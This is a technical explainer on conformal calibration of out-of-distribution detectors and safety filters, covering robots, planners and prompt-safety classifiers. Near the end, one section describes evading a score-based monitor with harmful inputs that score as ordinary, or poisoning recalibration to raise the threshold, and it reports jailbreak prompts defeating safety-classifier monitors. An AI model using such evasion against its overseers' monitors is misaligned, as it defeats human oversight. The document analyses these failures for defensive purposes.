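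With both percentages set to 5%, at least 95% of normal trajectories are guaranteed to have u at or below ε for at least 95% of their steps. A normal trajectory of 100 steps can therefore contain five false alarms and still count as a success. Using the highest u in each trajectory instead would rule out such alarms, but Seo and colleagues found that this tends to set the threshold too high, because one noisy step can determine a trajectory's score. The detector then misses many OOD steps.

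The real robot's calibration sets were small. The last column below, derived from the Beta law, gives the share of normal trajectories with too many steps above ε.

| Task | Calibration trajectories | Target | Rate exceeded by one calibration set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 500 | 5% | 6.7% |
| Simulated block removal | 100 | 5% | 8.9% |
| Jenga with a real robot | 30 | 10% | 19.5% |

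The car experiment shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The training data contained no failures, so the filter depended entirely on its OOD threshold. With the calibrated threshold, the filter treated 5% of unsafe states as safe and 7% of safe states as unsafe. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter treated 56% of unsafe states as safe. When they lowered it by 0.3, the filter treated 15% of safe states as unsafe.

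In the block task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with a score that includes noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

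The second row shows roughly how UNISafe would behave with an infinite threshold. In the last row, the score does not distinguish noise from unfamiliarity, so the filter interferes with many ordinary actions and the robot often fails to finish.

On the Jenga task, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter for known failures. The OOD limit helps less when the training data already cover the dangers. In another car experiment, the filter for known failures classified states as accurately as UNISafe once the training data included 1,000 random drives, many of them with failures.

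UNISafe does not guarantee that the robot as a whole is safe. The conformal rule limits how often familiar trajectories are flagged as unfamiliar, but the fallback policy is trained with reinforcement learning and can fail.

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* describes a simpler design, in which a flag switches between two complete controllers. Ten small networks predict a pedestrian's path. The car avoids only the predicted path unless the networks' predictions differ by more than the threshold, in which case it avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at top speed.

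In simulations, the switching car got past ordinary pedestrians 60% of the time and never hit one who ran straight at it. A car that always relied on the predictions got past ordinary pedestrians 70% of the time but collided with those who ran at it. A car that always used the cautious controller had no collisions but consistently failed to reach its destination. With an infinite threshold, the switching car would always rely on the predictions, and with a threshold of zero it would always use the cautious controller.

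### How the score limits the controller's freedom

Calibrating the threshold on dangerous examples can also limit how often a controller accepts a dangerous action. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, did this with a robot that tilted an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice. A world model predicted the probability of a spill, and the controller stopped the movement if that probability exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold using 50 spills, with a 12% limit on the chance of allowing a spill.

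One experiment compared a world model that used only a camera with one that also used a touch sensor. With full bottles, both controllers let the robot spill rice in 14% of 50 trials, close to the limit. With empty bottles, where pouring was harmless, the controller with touch allowed 60% of the movements and the camera-only controller allowed 18%. The camera could not show whether the bottle was full, so many real spills received low predicted probabilities. To catch enough of them, the camera-only controller needed a threshold of 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the controller with touch. Both had the same number of calibration examples, so the difference came from the score.

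With fewer than eight spills in the calibration set, this threshold would have blocked every movement. An OOD threshold calibrated on equally few normal examples would have allowed every movement, because it is calibrated to limit false alarms rather than missed dangers.

### Planning with a safety margin

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, calculate a safety margin for robots whose planners rely on an inaccurate model of how they move. The method has five steps:

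1. Draw planning problems at random, each with a starting point, a goal and obstacles.
2. Use the inaccurate model to find ten plans for each problem, and carry them out on the true system.
3. Record the largest gap between the planned and actual states at any moment in any of the ten plans. This is the problem's score.
4. Rank the scores and compute the conformal threshold q.
5. For a new problem, enlarge every obstacle by q and shrink the goal by q on all sides. Then plan as usual with the inaccurate model.

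If the robot stays within q of its plan, it cannot hit an obstacle and must finish inside the original goal. It stays within q with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets and new problems. The method works with any planner because it changes only the map that the planner receives. However, the proof uses the largest gap over every workable plan, which ten plans can only approximate.

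The simulated tests of the method used a 25-by-25 map with five round obstacles and a goal of radius 5. A threshold above 5 would remove the whole goal and leave no permitted plan. The tests used 100 calibration problems and 100 new ones for each simulated system, with the required coverage, 1 − α, varied from 30% to 90%.

Higher coverage requires a larger q, so the planner found plans for moderately fewer problems, but those plans were more reliable. A simulated four-rotor drone completed about 80% of its tasks at a required coverage of 30%, and 100% at a required coverage of 90%. Without a margin, it completed about 55% of the same tasks. Completion was well above 30% when the required coverage was 30%, partly because a drone can stray further than q without hitting anything.

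These completion rates exclude problems for which the planner found no plan with the margin, and the guarantee does not quite apply to the remaining problems. If the planner finds a plan for a share s of problems, up to α/s of those plans could fail, which is 20% when α = 0.1 and s = 0.5. In the experiments, completion was still at least as high as the required coverage at every level.

Natraj and colleagues varied the required coverage but kept n at 100, so their results do not show how calibration size affects planning. With 100 problems, q would be infinite at a required coverage of 99.5%.

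### How calibration size affects the margin

Suppose that prediction errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 m. The probability that an error exceeds x metres is then e^(−x). At α = 0.05, the true bound is ln 20, or 3.00 m, so a robot with 3.5 m of clearance should be able to pass an obstacle. Whether the controller allows this depends on the calibration set.

| | n = 19 | n = 199 |
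|---|---|---|
| Score used as the threshold | highest | tenth highest |
| Average threshold | 3.55 m | 3.04 m |
| Standard deviation | 1.26 m | 0.32 m |
| Chance that 3.5 m is too little clearance | 44% | about 8% |
| Chance that more than 10% of new errors exceed the threshold | 13.5% | 0.4% |

With 19 calibration errors, the controller has a 44% chance of getting a threshold that permanently blocks this safe plan, and a 13.5% chance of getting one that fails at least twice as often as intended. Going from 19 to 199 errors makes both much rarer. It lowers the average margin by only about half a metre, so the main benefit is that the margin varies less.

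A planner can also use a calibration-conditional guarantee. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) does this by choosing a stricter target from the Beta distribution. In the exponential example, 95% confidence that at most 5% of errors exceed the margin requires at least 59 calibration examples, and with 59 the average margin is 4.66 m. The average falls to 3.79 m with 199 examples and to about 3.2 m with 1,999.

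Averaging several thresholds is a less effective remedy. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a monitor for two-armed robots that randomly splits the calibration trajectories in half 32 times, computes a threshold from one half each time, and averages the results. This makes the threshold depend less on any one split, but the rank argument does not apply to an average of thresholds. In the exponential example, averaging over halves of 38 errors gives a standard deviation of about 0.85 m, while ranking 39 errors once gives 0.79 m and keeps the guarantee.

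*Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (Vahs, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the number of examples does change. The experiment simulated a quadrotor whose mass and moment of inertia could differ from their nominal values by up to 50%. At each control step, the controller draws several plausible values for these properties and simulates each candidate plan with all of them. The conformal rule sets how many of the simulated flights must stay safe before the drone can use the plan. If too few stay safe, the drone follows a backup plan designed to be as safe as possible.

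| Required probability of safety | Samples | Tracking error | Time per control step | Safe runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 0.17 | 9.2 ms | 97 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.17 | 10.1 ms | 100 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.19 | 10.7 ms | 99 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.19 | 11.4 ms | 100 |

The differences in safety are small enough to be due to chance. Vahs and colleagues attribute the slightly larger tracking errors at the higher settings to more cautious flying. But the number of samples and the required probability increase together, so we cannot separate their effects using the table. In every row, the conformal rule requires all the sampled flights to be safe, so adding samples makes the test stricter. An experiment could isolate the effect of the number of samples by fixing the required probability at, for example, 90% and comparing 9, 99 and 999 samples.

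The samples also come from the controller's estimate of the drone's properties. As Vahs and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee holds only if that estimate matches the true distribution, and drawing more samples cannot ensure that it does.

A large calibration set does not always make a low error rate practical. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes a planner that uses conformal bounds on a world model's errors. For a rope-handling task, the conformal step used 40,000 of the 80,000 recorded transitions in the calibration data. With that many scores, the rank rule would allow an error rate as low as 0.0025%, but the target was 40%. The size of the model's errors probably limited the planner more than the number of examples did, because a stricter target would have required a larger bound and left the planner less room to move.

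### The cost of long horizons

Suppose that the robot should stay within its margins throughout a 20-step plan with probability 95%. One solution is to give each step its own margin and an equal share of the permitted error, 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The probability that at least one margin fails is then at most the sum of the 20 shares, 0.05. However, each margin needs at least 1/0.0025 − 1 = 399 calibration trajectories. If the developer instead scores each trajectory by its largest error at any step, 19 are enough.

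With unlimited data, the two methods can give similar margins. If the error at every step is exponential with a mean of 1 m, splitting α gives a margin of 5.99 m. Using each trajectory's largest error gives 5.97 m if the errors at different steps are independent, and 3.00 m if each trajectory has the same error at every step. But with only 399 trajectories, each of the 20 split margins is the highest of the 399 errors at its step. These margins average 6.57 m with a standard deviation of 1.28 m, and any one of them can block a plan.

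A single margin for the whole plan wastes space if errors grow with time. For example, if the typical error is 0.05 m after one step and 1 m after 20, a constant margin of 3 m is far too large for the first step. The developer can make the margin widen along the plan by scaling the errors at each step, as Liu and colleagues do in their robot monitor.

A threshold set for single points in time causes more false alarms than intended when it is applied across a whole horizon. In a test on recorded city traffic, the pedestrian detector described above had 100 calibration examples and a false alarm rate of about 4% at each point in time. It flagged a trajectory if any point exceeded the threshold, which happened for 869 of 6,230 normal trajectories (13.9%). If alarms at different points were independent, the rate would reach that level after about four points.

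Even a guarantee for a complete plan may be too narrow, because many controllers follow only the beginning of each plan before making a new one. A car that replans ten times a second makes 6,000 plans in ten minutes. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) addresses this by taking the largest score over all the planning windows in a driving session. The guarantee then applies to an entire new session, and n is the number of sessions.

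### Computing time and memory

Calibration-set size affects whether any plan satisfies the constraint, because it changes the threshold, but it has almost no effect on how long the controller takes to check the constraint. A binary search through a sorted list of 10,000 scores takes about 14 comparisons, and the list takes up about 80 kilobytes. If α is fixed, the controller can store just the threshold and make one comparison.

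The score itself can take much more computation. UNISafe's ensemble needs 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, and computing a new latent state with its uncertainty takes just under 0.1 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. Computing a nearest-neighbour score requires searching stored examples. If a detector stores 10,000 latent states of 1,536 numbers each, the size used in UNISafe's robot tasks, a simple search needs about 15 million multiplications and 61 megabytes of memory. A planner that checks 1,000 candidate plans of 20 steps each must compute 20,000 such scores, which takes about 300 billion multiplications. In a detector with a single split, the stored examples come from the training set, so adding calibration examples does not slow the search.

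Full conformal prediction does not separate training data from calibration data, and some scores make it practical to compute. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback* (2025) describes a warning system for a quadrotor, based on 25 flights that had become unsafe. With a nearest-neighbour score, a direct formula lets the system use all 25 flights both to classify new states and to calibrate. A random forest would have needed 26 model fits for each new state, so the random-forest version used for comparison trained on 15 flights and calibrated on only 10. By the rank rule, the lowest error rate that 10 examples can guarantee is 9.1%, compared with 3.8% for 25.

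Constraints inside an optimiser can be expensive too. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, searched for the cheapest design of a chemical reactor with a product flow of at least 50. One model predicted the flow and another predicted the size of the error. The optimiser accepted a design only if

predicted flow − q × predicted error ≥ 50.

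The value of q was computed beforehand from 200 calibration examples. The optimiser receives only this number, so the problem would be no larger with 200,000. An alternative method included up to 50 separate networks in the optimisation and took roughly 100 times as long. With a 10% limit on failures, the conformal method met its target in 100 test problems, but the quantity that the optimiser was trying to improve was about 7% worse.

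If the model predicts poorly, q can be so large that no design satisfies the constraint. More calibration examples would not solve this, because they would only make the estimate of the large errors more accurate.

The optimiser also creates a problem for the guarantee because the calibration examples came from randomly chosen designs, while the optimiser searches for designs that seem cheap and still produce enough. It may therefore select designs whose flow the model overestimates, and these could fail more often than the calibration examples suggest. To restore the guarantee, Ovalle and colleagues assume that, among designs that really work, passing the constraint does not affect the chance that a design's conformal interval contains its true flow. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail if the optimiser concentrates on regions where the intervals are unreliable.

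## When normal inputs no longer resemble the calibration set

The reactor optimiser tends to choose designs that differ from its calibration examples. More often, inputs shift because the surroundings change. When a workshop replaces a camera or a company starts serving customers in another country, the everyday inputs no longer resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Strictly speaking, all of these inputs are now OOD, but the operator may still regard most of them as ordinary and count flags on those as false alarms. The guarantee no longer limits how often these false alarms occur.

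### Why a larger calibration set does not help

Suppose calibration scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and α = 0.05. As the calibration set grows, the threshold approaches 1.645, which 5% of such scores exceed. If the scores of normal inputs then rise by half a standard deviation, 12.6% of them will exceed 1.645. A threshold of 2.145 would bring that share back to 5%, but adding more old examples to the calibration set won't raise the threshold that far.

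The Beta law describes the whole range of outcomes. Let R be the share of old normal inputs that score above the threshold. R still follows the same Beta distribution, because the calibration examples have not changed. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* shows that the new false alarm rate is G(R), where G is a fixed function that depends on the two score distributions but not on n. For the half-point shift,

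G(r) = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − r) − 0.5),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A larger n only concentrates R around α, and therefore the new rate around G(α).

| n | Average false alarm rate | Middle 90% of detectors | Chance that the rate is at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 11.6% | 1.1% to 29.0% | 26% |
| 199 | 12.5% | 7.8% to 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 1,999 | 12.6% | 11.0% to 14.2% | practically 0 |

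The smallest set gives the best chance of staying within the limit, but only because its threshold is so erratic.

The same shift multiplies the false alarm rate by a larger factor at stricter targets: 2.5 at a 5% target, 3.4 at 1% and 4.8 at 0.1%. A change in spread has a similar effect. In an example from *Transported Beta Laws*, the scores are the sizes of prediction errors. When these errors become 10% larger, coverage falls from 90% to about 87%, so a detector with a 10% target would raise false alarms on about 13% of normal inputs. With a 1% target, the false alarm rate would be nearly double the target.

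If the scores fall by half a standard deviation instead, the false alarm rate drops to 1.6%, but the threshold is now higher than it needs to be. With OOD scores centred on 2, the detector catches 64% of OOD inputs, while a threshold suited to the new normal inputs would catch 80%.

### Should a detector flag harmless change?

Suppose the half-point shift comes from a new camera and the model works as well as before. If every flag stops a robot, one ordinary image in eight now stops it unnecessarily. But if the developer tested the model only with the old camera, nobody knows yet that it works with the new one, and the detector is meant to warn in such cases.

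The p-value can't show which changes are acceptable, as the flags on harmlessly reworded banking requests showed. The developer has to decide which changes to tolerate, and can implement that decision by choosing the calibration data. If half the calibration images come from each camera, the threshold rises from 1.645 to about 1.95, and the overall false alarm rate returns to 5% when both cameras are equally common. However, the detection rate for the same OOD inputs falls from 64% to 52%.

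Flags on single inputs are also a poor way to detect a shift in the whole population. After the half-point shift, 87% of inputs still go unflagged, and the old false alarm rate would account for about 40% of the flags. Monitoring the average score across the stream would easily detect the shift, because the average of 100 independent scores would lie five standard errors above the old mean.

### Weighting the calibration examples

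Sometimes the kinds of normal input stay the same and only their proportions change. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and labels does not. For a detector that ignores labels, covariate shift means that normal inputs now come from a distribution Q, while the calibration examples came from a different distribution P.

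In 2019, Tibshirani and others showed how to restore the conformal guarantee by weighting the calibration examples. The weight w(x) is the density of Q at x divided by the density of P, so it measures how much more common inputs like x have become. The weighted p-value of a new input x is

p = [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) over calibration examples that score at least as high as x] / [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) over all calibration examples].

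With equal weights, this is the ordinary p-value. The proof changes in one place. If we know the n+1 inputs but not which of them is the new one, each has a probability of being the new one proportional to its weight, instead of an equal probability. The p-value adds up these probabilities for all inputs at least as strange as x.

For example, a system might have 200 calibration images, 180 from daytime and 20 from night-time, while half of the images it now receives are from night-time. Each daytime calibration image then has weight 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night-time one has weight 0.5/0.1, or 5. The calibration weights add up to 200.

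The smallest possible p-value is w(x) / (w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ)), which now depends on the new input. It is 0.003 for a daytime image and 0.024 for a night-time one, compared with 0.005 for both without weights. At α = 0.01, this detector can flag a daytime image but never a night-time one, however strange. When the weights average 1, a flag on input x requires

n ≥ w(x) × (1/α − 1),

which comes to 495 examples for night-time images instead of 99.

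Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that P must be able to produce any input that Q can. If the calibration set could never have included night-time images, no weights can make up for the missing scores. Very little overlap is almost as bad. If only one of the 200 calibration images is a night-time image, it has a weight of 100, half the total, and no night-time input can get a p-value below 1/3.

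The effective sample size summarises how unevenly the weights are spread:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when all weights are equal. In the example, it is 72 with 20 night-time images and about 4 with one. *Beyond Validity* warns that n_eff is not an exact replacement for n in conformal guarantees. Two calibration sets with the same n_eff can still differ in power, because OOD detection depends on how much weight lies among the highest scores.

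For the half-point shift, n_eff understates how much harder weighting makes it to flag high-scoring inputs. If the weights depend only on the score s, they are e^(0.5s − 0.125), and n_eff is about 78% of n. But an input with a score of 4 has a weight of 6.5, so its smallest possible p-value is about 6.5 times as high as without weighting. Flagging it at α = 0.01 takes about 650 calibration examples.

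### Weighting in a search for new particles

In practice the weights are unknown and have to be estimated, usually by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from recent unlabelled ones and converting its probabilities into density ratios. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* tests this method on simulated particle-accelerator collisions.

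A new particle would show up as a surplus of collisions in a narrow range of masses. The detector therefore calibrates on collisions outside that range, which contain almost no signal, and tests those inside it. It scores each collision with a decision-tree classifier that uses four features of the collision debris but not the mass. These features vary with mass even in ordinary collisions, and the average score of ordinary collisions was 0.283 outside the range and 0.292 inside.

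This small difference raised the false alarm rate from the intended 5% to 8.7%, and the rate stayed there as the calibration set grew from 100 to 380,000 collisions. The extra flags all came from ordinary collisions but would look like a discovery at about 46 standard deviations, so flagging harmless change is plainly an error here.

Weighting brought the false alarm rate back to about 5% at every calibration size. With the largest sets, the rate settled a few tenths of a percentage point above the target, which the study attributes to errors in the estimated weights. Weighting also made the smallest attainable p-value about 2.4 times as large, so the study advises roughly doubling the calibration set.

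Weighting also made signals harder to detect. When 1% of the collisions in the range were signal, weighting raised the median p-value of signal collisions from 0.049 to 0.087, and with 5% signal it raised the median from 0.048 to 0.105. The classifier that estimates the weights is trained on everything in the range, so it treats part of the signal as a change in the normal inputs. An OOD detector that estimates its weights from live traffic has the same problem if that traffic already contains OOD inputs. The false alarm rate still stayed at or below 5%, even when signal made up 20% of the range.

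### OOD examples in the calibration set

A bank's archive of legitimate payments probably contains a few frauds that nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that such contamination usually makes flags rarer. The missed frauds tend to have high scores, so they raise the threshold.

With 199 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If five of the examples are OOD and outscore all the others, the threshold is the fifth-highest score among the 194 normal examples, and the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 5/195, or 2.6%.

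In general, let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of normal and OOD examples in the calibration set, and let F be the expected share of those OOD examples that score at or below the threshold. Bashari and colleagues prove that

P(flag | the input is normal) ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F).

The false alarm rate therefore stays within α as long as F is at most 1 − α, meaning that the stray examples score above the threshold at least as often as they would with a random score. This should hold if the score is reasonably accurate and nobody has planted examples to defeat it.

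The formula also gives a bound when the condition fails. In the worst case, F is 1 and the bound is α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1). If ten of 199 examples are OOD and all have very low scores, the bound for a 5% target is 5.3%.

Missed detections can be a much bigger problem, especially when α is below the share of OOD examples in the calibration set. Suppose that ten of the 199 calibration examples are OOD, that the score separates OOD inputs from normal ones perfectly, and that α = 0.02. The threshold is the fourth-highest calibration score, which belongs to an OOD example. The detector therefore flags a new OOD input from the same source with probability 4/11, or about 36%. With a clean calibration set, it would flag every such input.

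Deleting the highest scores without checking them is risky, because some belong to normal inputs, and the threshold then falls too far. The cleaning method that Bashari and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. Score the calibration examples and pick out the m highest.
2. Have a person label those m examples.
3. Remove only the ones that are OOD, and compute p-values from the rest.

If m is at most α(n+1) and the remaining OOD examples still tend to score high, the false alarm rate exceeds α by at most 1/(n₀+1). The table shows averages over six image datasets with α = 0.01 and m = 50, with detections given relative to the result without cleaning.

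| Calibration set | False alarms, 1% contamination | False alarms, 5% contamination | Detections, 1% contamination | Detections, 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Highest scores deleted unchecked | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| 50 highest checked, OOD removed | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Only the normal examples among 50 chosen at random | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
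| All OOD examples removed | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |

Unchecked deletion finds the most OOD inputs only because it exceeds the false alarm limit. Checking the 50 highest-scoring examples comes close to a perfectly clean set. Checking 50 random examples instead leaves a calibration set too small to flag anything at this limit.

### Responding to a shift

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a system in which a shift alarm triggers reweighting. The experiments used four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. For each classifier, a monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions). Leong set the alarm threshold from 50 streams without a shift.

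Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered collections, most of them harmful. All 800 runs raised an alarm. In 86.8% of them, the first alarm came after the change and a matching stream without the change raised no alarm. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Replacing harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones is a large change, so slow drift in ordinary traffic could take much longer to detect.

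The system's response to an alarm worked less well. It reweighted 300 calibration examples to try to restore 90% coverage of the classifier's label sets, estimating the weights with a logistic regression on 768 to 4,096 features per prompt. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every calibration example got the lowest permitted weight. Because these weights were equal, they corrected nothing, yet n_eff was 300, its highest possible value, and someone who checked only n_eff would have concluded that the old and new prompts overlapped perfectly.

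For Llama Guard, one of these classifiers, coverage fell from 89% to 54% on prompts written to bypass safety rules, and reweighting added only 2 points. When Leong compressed the features to 32 numbers before reweighting, coverage rose to 88.5%, but with 128 numbers the weights collapsed again. Part of the problem was having too many features for too few examples. For another classifier, the regression separated two random portions of the same data with 94% accuracy on its training prompts, but did barely better than chance on held-out ones. The experiment also went beyond covariate shift, because all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so even exact weights would not have guaranteed 90% coverage.

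When Leong ran one monitor on a varied set of harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and computer code, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

After an alarm, somebody therefore has to look at a sample of the new inputs before recalibrating an OOD detector. Recalibrating on the mixed harmless traffic was the right response, but recalibrating on the harmful prompts would have made the detector accept them.

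Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe what a developer can do after deciding that the new population is legitimate. Their method has no automatic trigger and needs a small labelled sample from that population:

1. Split the sample at random into two parts.
2. Run the old model on the first part, and train a small "audit" model to predict when the old model is right.
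3. Use the audit model's output to adjust the old model's label probabilities.
4. Calibrate the prediction sets on the second part.

The tests used samples of 200 to 5,000 simulated examples and 200 to 2,000 images of tissue that might contain tumours. In the tissue test, 90% of the images came from the hospital whose data had trained the old model and 10% from another hospital. Every method reached the 90% coverage target overall, as it should after calibration on the new population. But without the audit model, coverage was well below 90% on images where the old model was unreliable. The audit model improved coverage on those images and kept the prediction sets about as small. Retraining the old model on the same few labels gave unnecessarily large sets.

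This approach is relevant to harmless change because the audit model predicts whether the old model will fail, not whether the input is unfamiliar. A developer could use the predicted chance of failure as a nonconformity score. The new camera's images would then score low if the old model handled them well. But the audit model learns only from failures in its labelled sample, so it may be wrong about kinds of input missing from that sample.

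### A large old set or a small recent one

When normal inputs have shifted, a large old calibration set gives a stable but biased threshold. Amall recent set gives one that is right on average but varies widely from sample to sample. Which is better depends on the size of the shift. The table uses the bell-curve example with α = 0.05. The last column gives the number of recent examples at which the standard deviation of the false alarm rate equals the error in the old set's false alarm rate.

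| Shift in standard deviations | False alarm rate with a very large old set | Recent examples needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.1% | about 380 |
| 0.25 | 8.2% | about 50 |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | fewer than 19 |

After a half-point shift, even the smallest usable recent set has a smaller typical error than the old calibration set. With 99 recent examples, the middle 90% of detectors have false alarm rates between 2.0% and 9.0%. If the scores have moved by only a tenth of a standard deviation, switching to a few dozen recent examples would increase the typical error.

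The old calibration set remains the better choice for longer when the false alarm target is strict. At α = 0.001, a detector needs 999 recent examples before it can flag anything. With the old set, a half-point shift would raise the false alarm rate to about 0.5%, which many operators would prefer to a detector that can't flag anything. They could also use a looser target until they have enough recent examples.

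Bashari and colleagues found a similar trade-off between large contaminated sets and small clean ones. When 1% of the full set was OOD, calibrating on only the normal examples among 50 labelled ones led to 71% as many detections as calibrating on the full set, at a 3% target. When 5% was OOD, the two approaches led to about the same number of detections.

Recent examples must also be a fair sample of normal inputs. Recalibrating only on inputs the detector didn't flag leaves out the normal inputs with the highest scores. With a 5% target and plenty of data, the first such recalibration raises the false alarm rate to 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%, and the second raises it to 14.3%, even if the inputs never change. To avoid this, the developer has to check the flagged inputs too and add the normal ones to the calibration set.

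### Inputs chosen to avoid a flag

An adversary who can influence the input can look for a harmful one with an ordinary score. The false alarm guarantee does not limit how often this succeeds. If the input's score equals the median of the normal scores, the chance of a flag at α = 0.05 is about 1 in 500,000 with 19 calibration examples, and even lower with 199. When Leong used harmful prompts altered to fool one of the classifiers, the monitor of that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

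The adversary does not need to know the exact threshold for such an attack, because an input that scores well inside the normal range will go unflagged under almost any calibration set. Defending against it requires a score that the adversary cannot easily keep low, or a safeguard that does not depend on the score.

Recalibration gives the adversary a second way to attack. If a system adds incoming inputs to its calibration set without checking them, an adversary can submit strange but harmless ones until their high scores raise the threshold. False alarms would become rarer as the threshold rose, so an operator who tracked only the false alarm rate would see nothing wrong.

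## Testing a finished detector

A test has to measure both the false alarm rate and the detection rate, on inputs that played no part in building the detector. A sensible order is:

1. Settle the scoring function, the calibration set and α.
2. Run the detector on fresh normal inputs, preferably collected after the calibration set and in the place where the detector will work. The share it flags estimates its false alarm rate.
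3. Run it on several named kinds of OOD input and record a detection rate for each kind.
4. If there are enough normal examples, repeat steps 2 and 3 with other calibration sets of the same size, to see how much the results depend on the draw.

If the developer changes the score or the threshold in response to the results, the next test needs new inputs, because the old ones have influenced the detector.

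### How much the observed rate varies by chance

Suppose α = 0.05 and the detector flags 75 of 1,000 fresh normal inputs, or 7.5%. Chance could explain the excess in two ways. The calibration draw may have produced a low threshold, so that the detector's true rate is above 5%, which is possible under the Beta law. The test set may also happen to contain a larger share of unusual inputs than is typical.

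The flags are not independent, because every test input faces the same threshold. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, works out the consequences from ranks alone. Let ℓ = ⌊(n+1)α⌋ as before, and suppose that the detector has flagged f of the first t test inputs. If all the scores are exchangeable and none tie, it flags the next input with probability

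(ℓ + f) / (n + t + 1).

Each flag makes the next one more likely, because it is evidence that the threshold is low. With n = 200, the first test input has a 10/201 (5.0%) chance of being flagged. After 10 of the first 100 inputs are flagged, the chance for the next input is 20/301 (6.6%). With n = 10,000, the same 10 flags barely change the chance.

The number of flags among m test inputs therefore follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial distribution whose probability is itself a random draw from a Beta distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard deviation of the observed rate as

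√( ℓ(n+1−ℓ)(n+m+1) / (m(n+1)²(n+2)) ).

This is close to √(α(1−α)(1/n + 1/m)), so a shortage of calibration examples and a shortage of test inputs do equal harm. For 75 flags in 1,000 inputs:

| n | Standard deviation from the calibration draw alone | Standard deviation of the observed rate | Distance above the expected rate | Chance of 75 or more flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 points | 1.7 points | 1.5 standard deviations | 8% |
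| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points | 2.6 standard deviations | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 3.5 standard deviations | under 0.1% |

With 200 calibration examples, about one correctly built detector in 12 would do this badly. With 10,000, the result is strong evidence of a fault, which could be a programming error, training examples in the calibration set, or test inputs that differ from the calibration examples. A tester who ignored the random variation between calibration sets would calculate 3.6 standard deviations in every row and might spend days looking for a bug in a correctly built detector.

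A rate far below the target may also be harmless. Language-model classifiers can give many inputs the same score. Bista and colleagues point out that ordinary p-values don't break these ties, which can only make flags rarer.

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that small test sets also distort estimates of how many detectors have too high a false alarm rate. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, about 8% of detectors have a true false alarm rate above 6%. If a developer built many such detectors and tested each on 500 normal inputs, about 17% would have a measured rate above 6%.

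### A correct program can produce an unacceptable detector

The table helps to check whether the developer has implemented the method correctly, but an operator usually wants to know whether this particular detector meets its required rate. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues observe that people usually check the marginal guarantee by measuring one predictor's coverage on a test set, although the guarantee describes an average over calibration sets.

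For the operator's question, n no longer matters because the threshold is now fixed. Each independent test input has the same unknown probability of being flagged, so the number of flags follows an ordinary binomial distribution. With 75 flags in 1,000 inputs, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is above about 6.2%. The detector with 200 calibration examples therefore passes the first test and fails the second. Its code may be correct, but it will keep raising too many false alarms until someone changes the threshold.

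A test on 1,000 inputs shows with 95% confidence that a detector meets a 5% limit only if the detector flags at most 38 of them, rather than 50. A detector with a true rate of 4% would pass this test only about 41% of the time. With 10,000 test inputs and the same confidence level, it would almost always pass.

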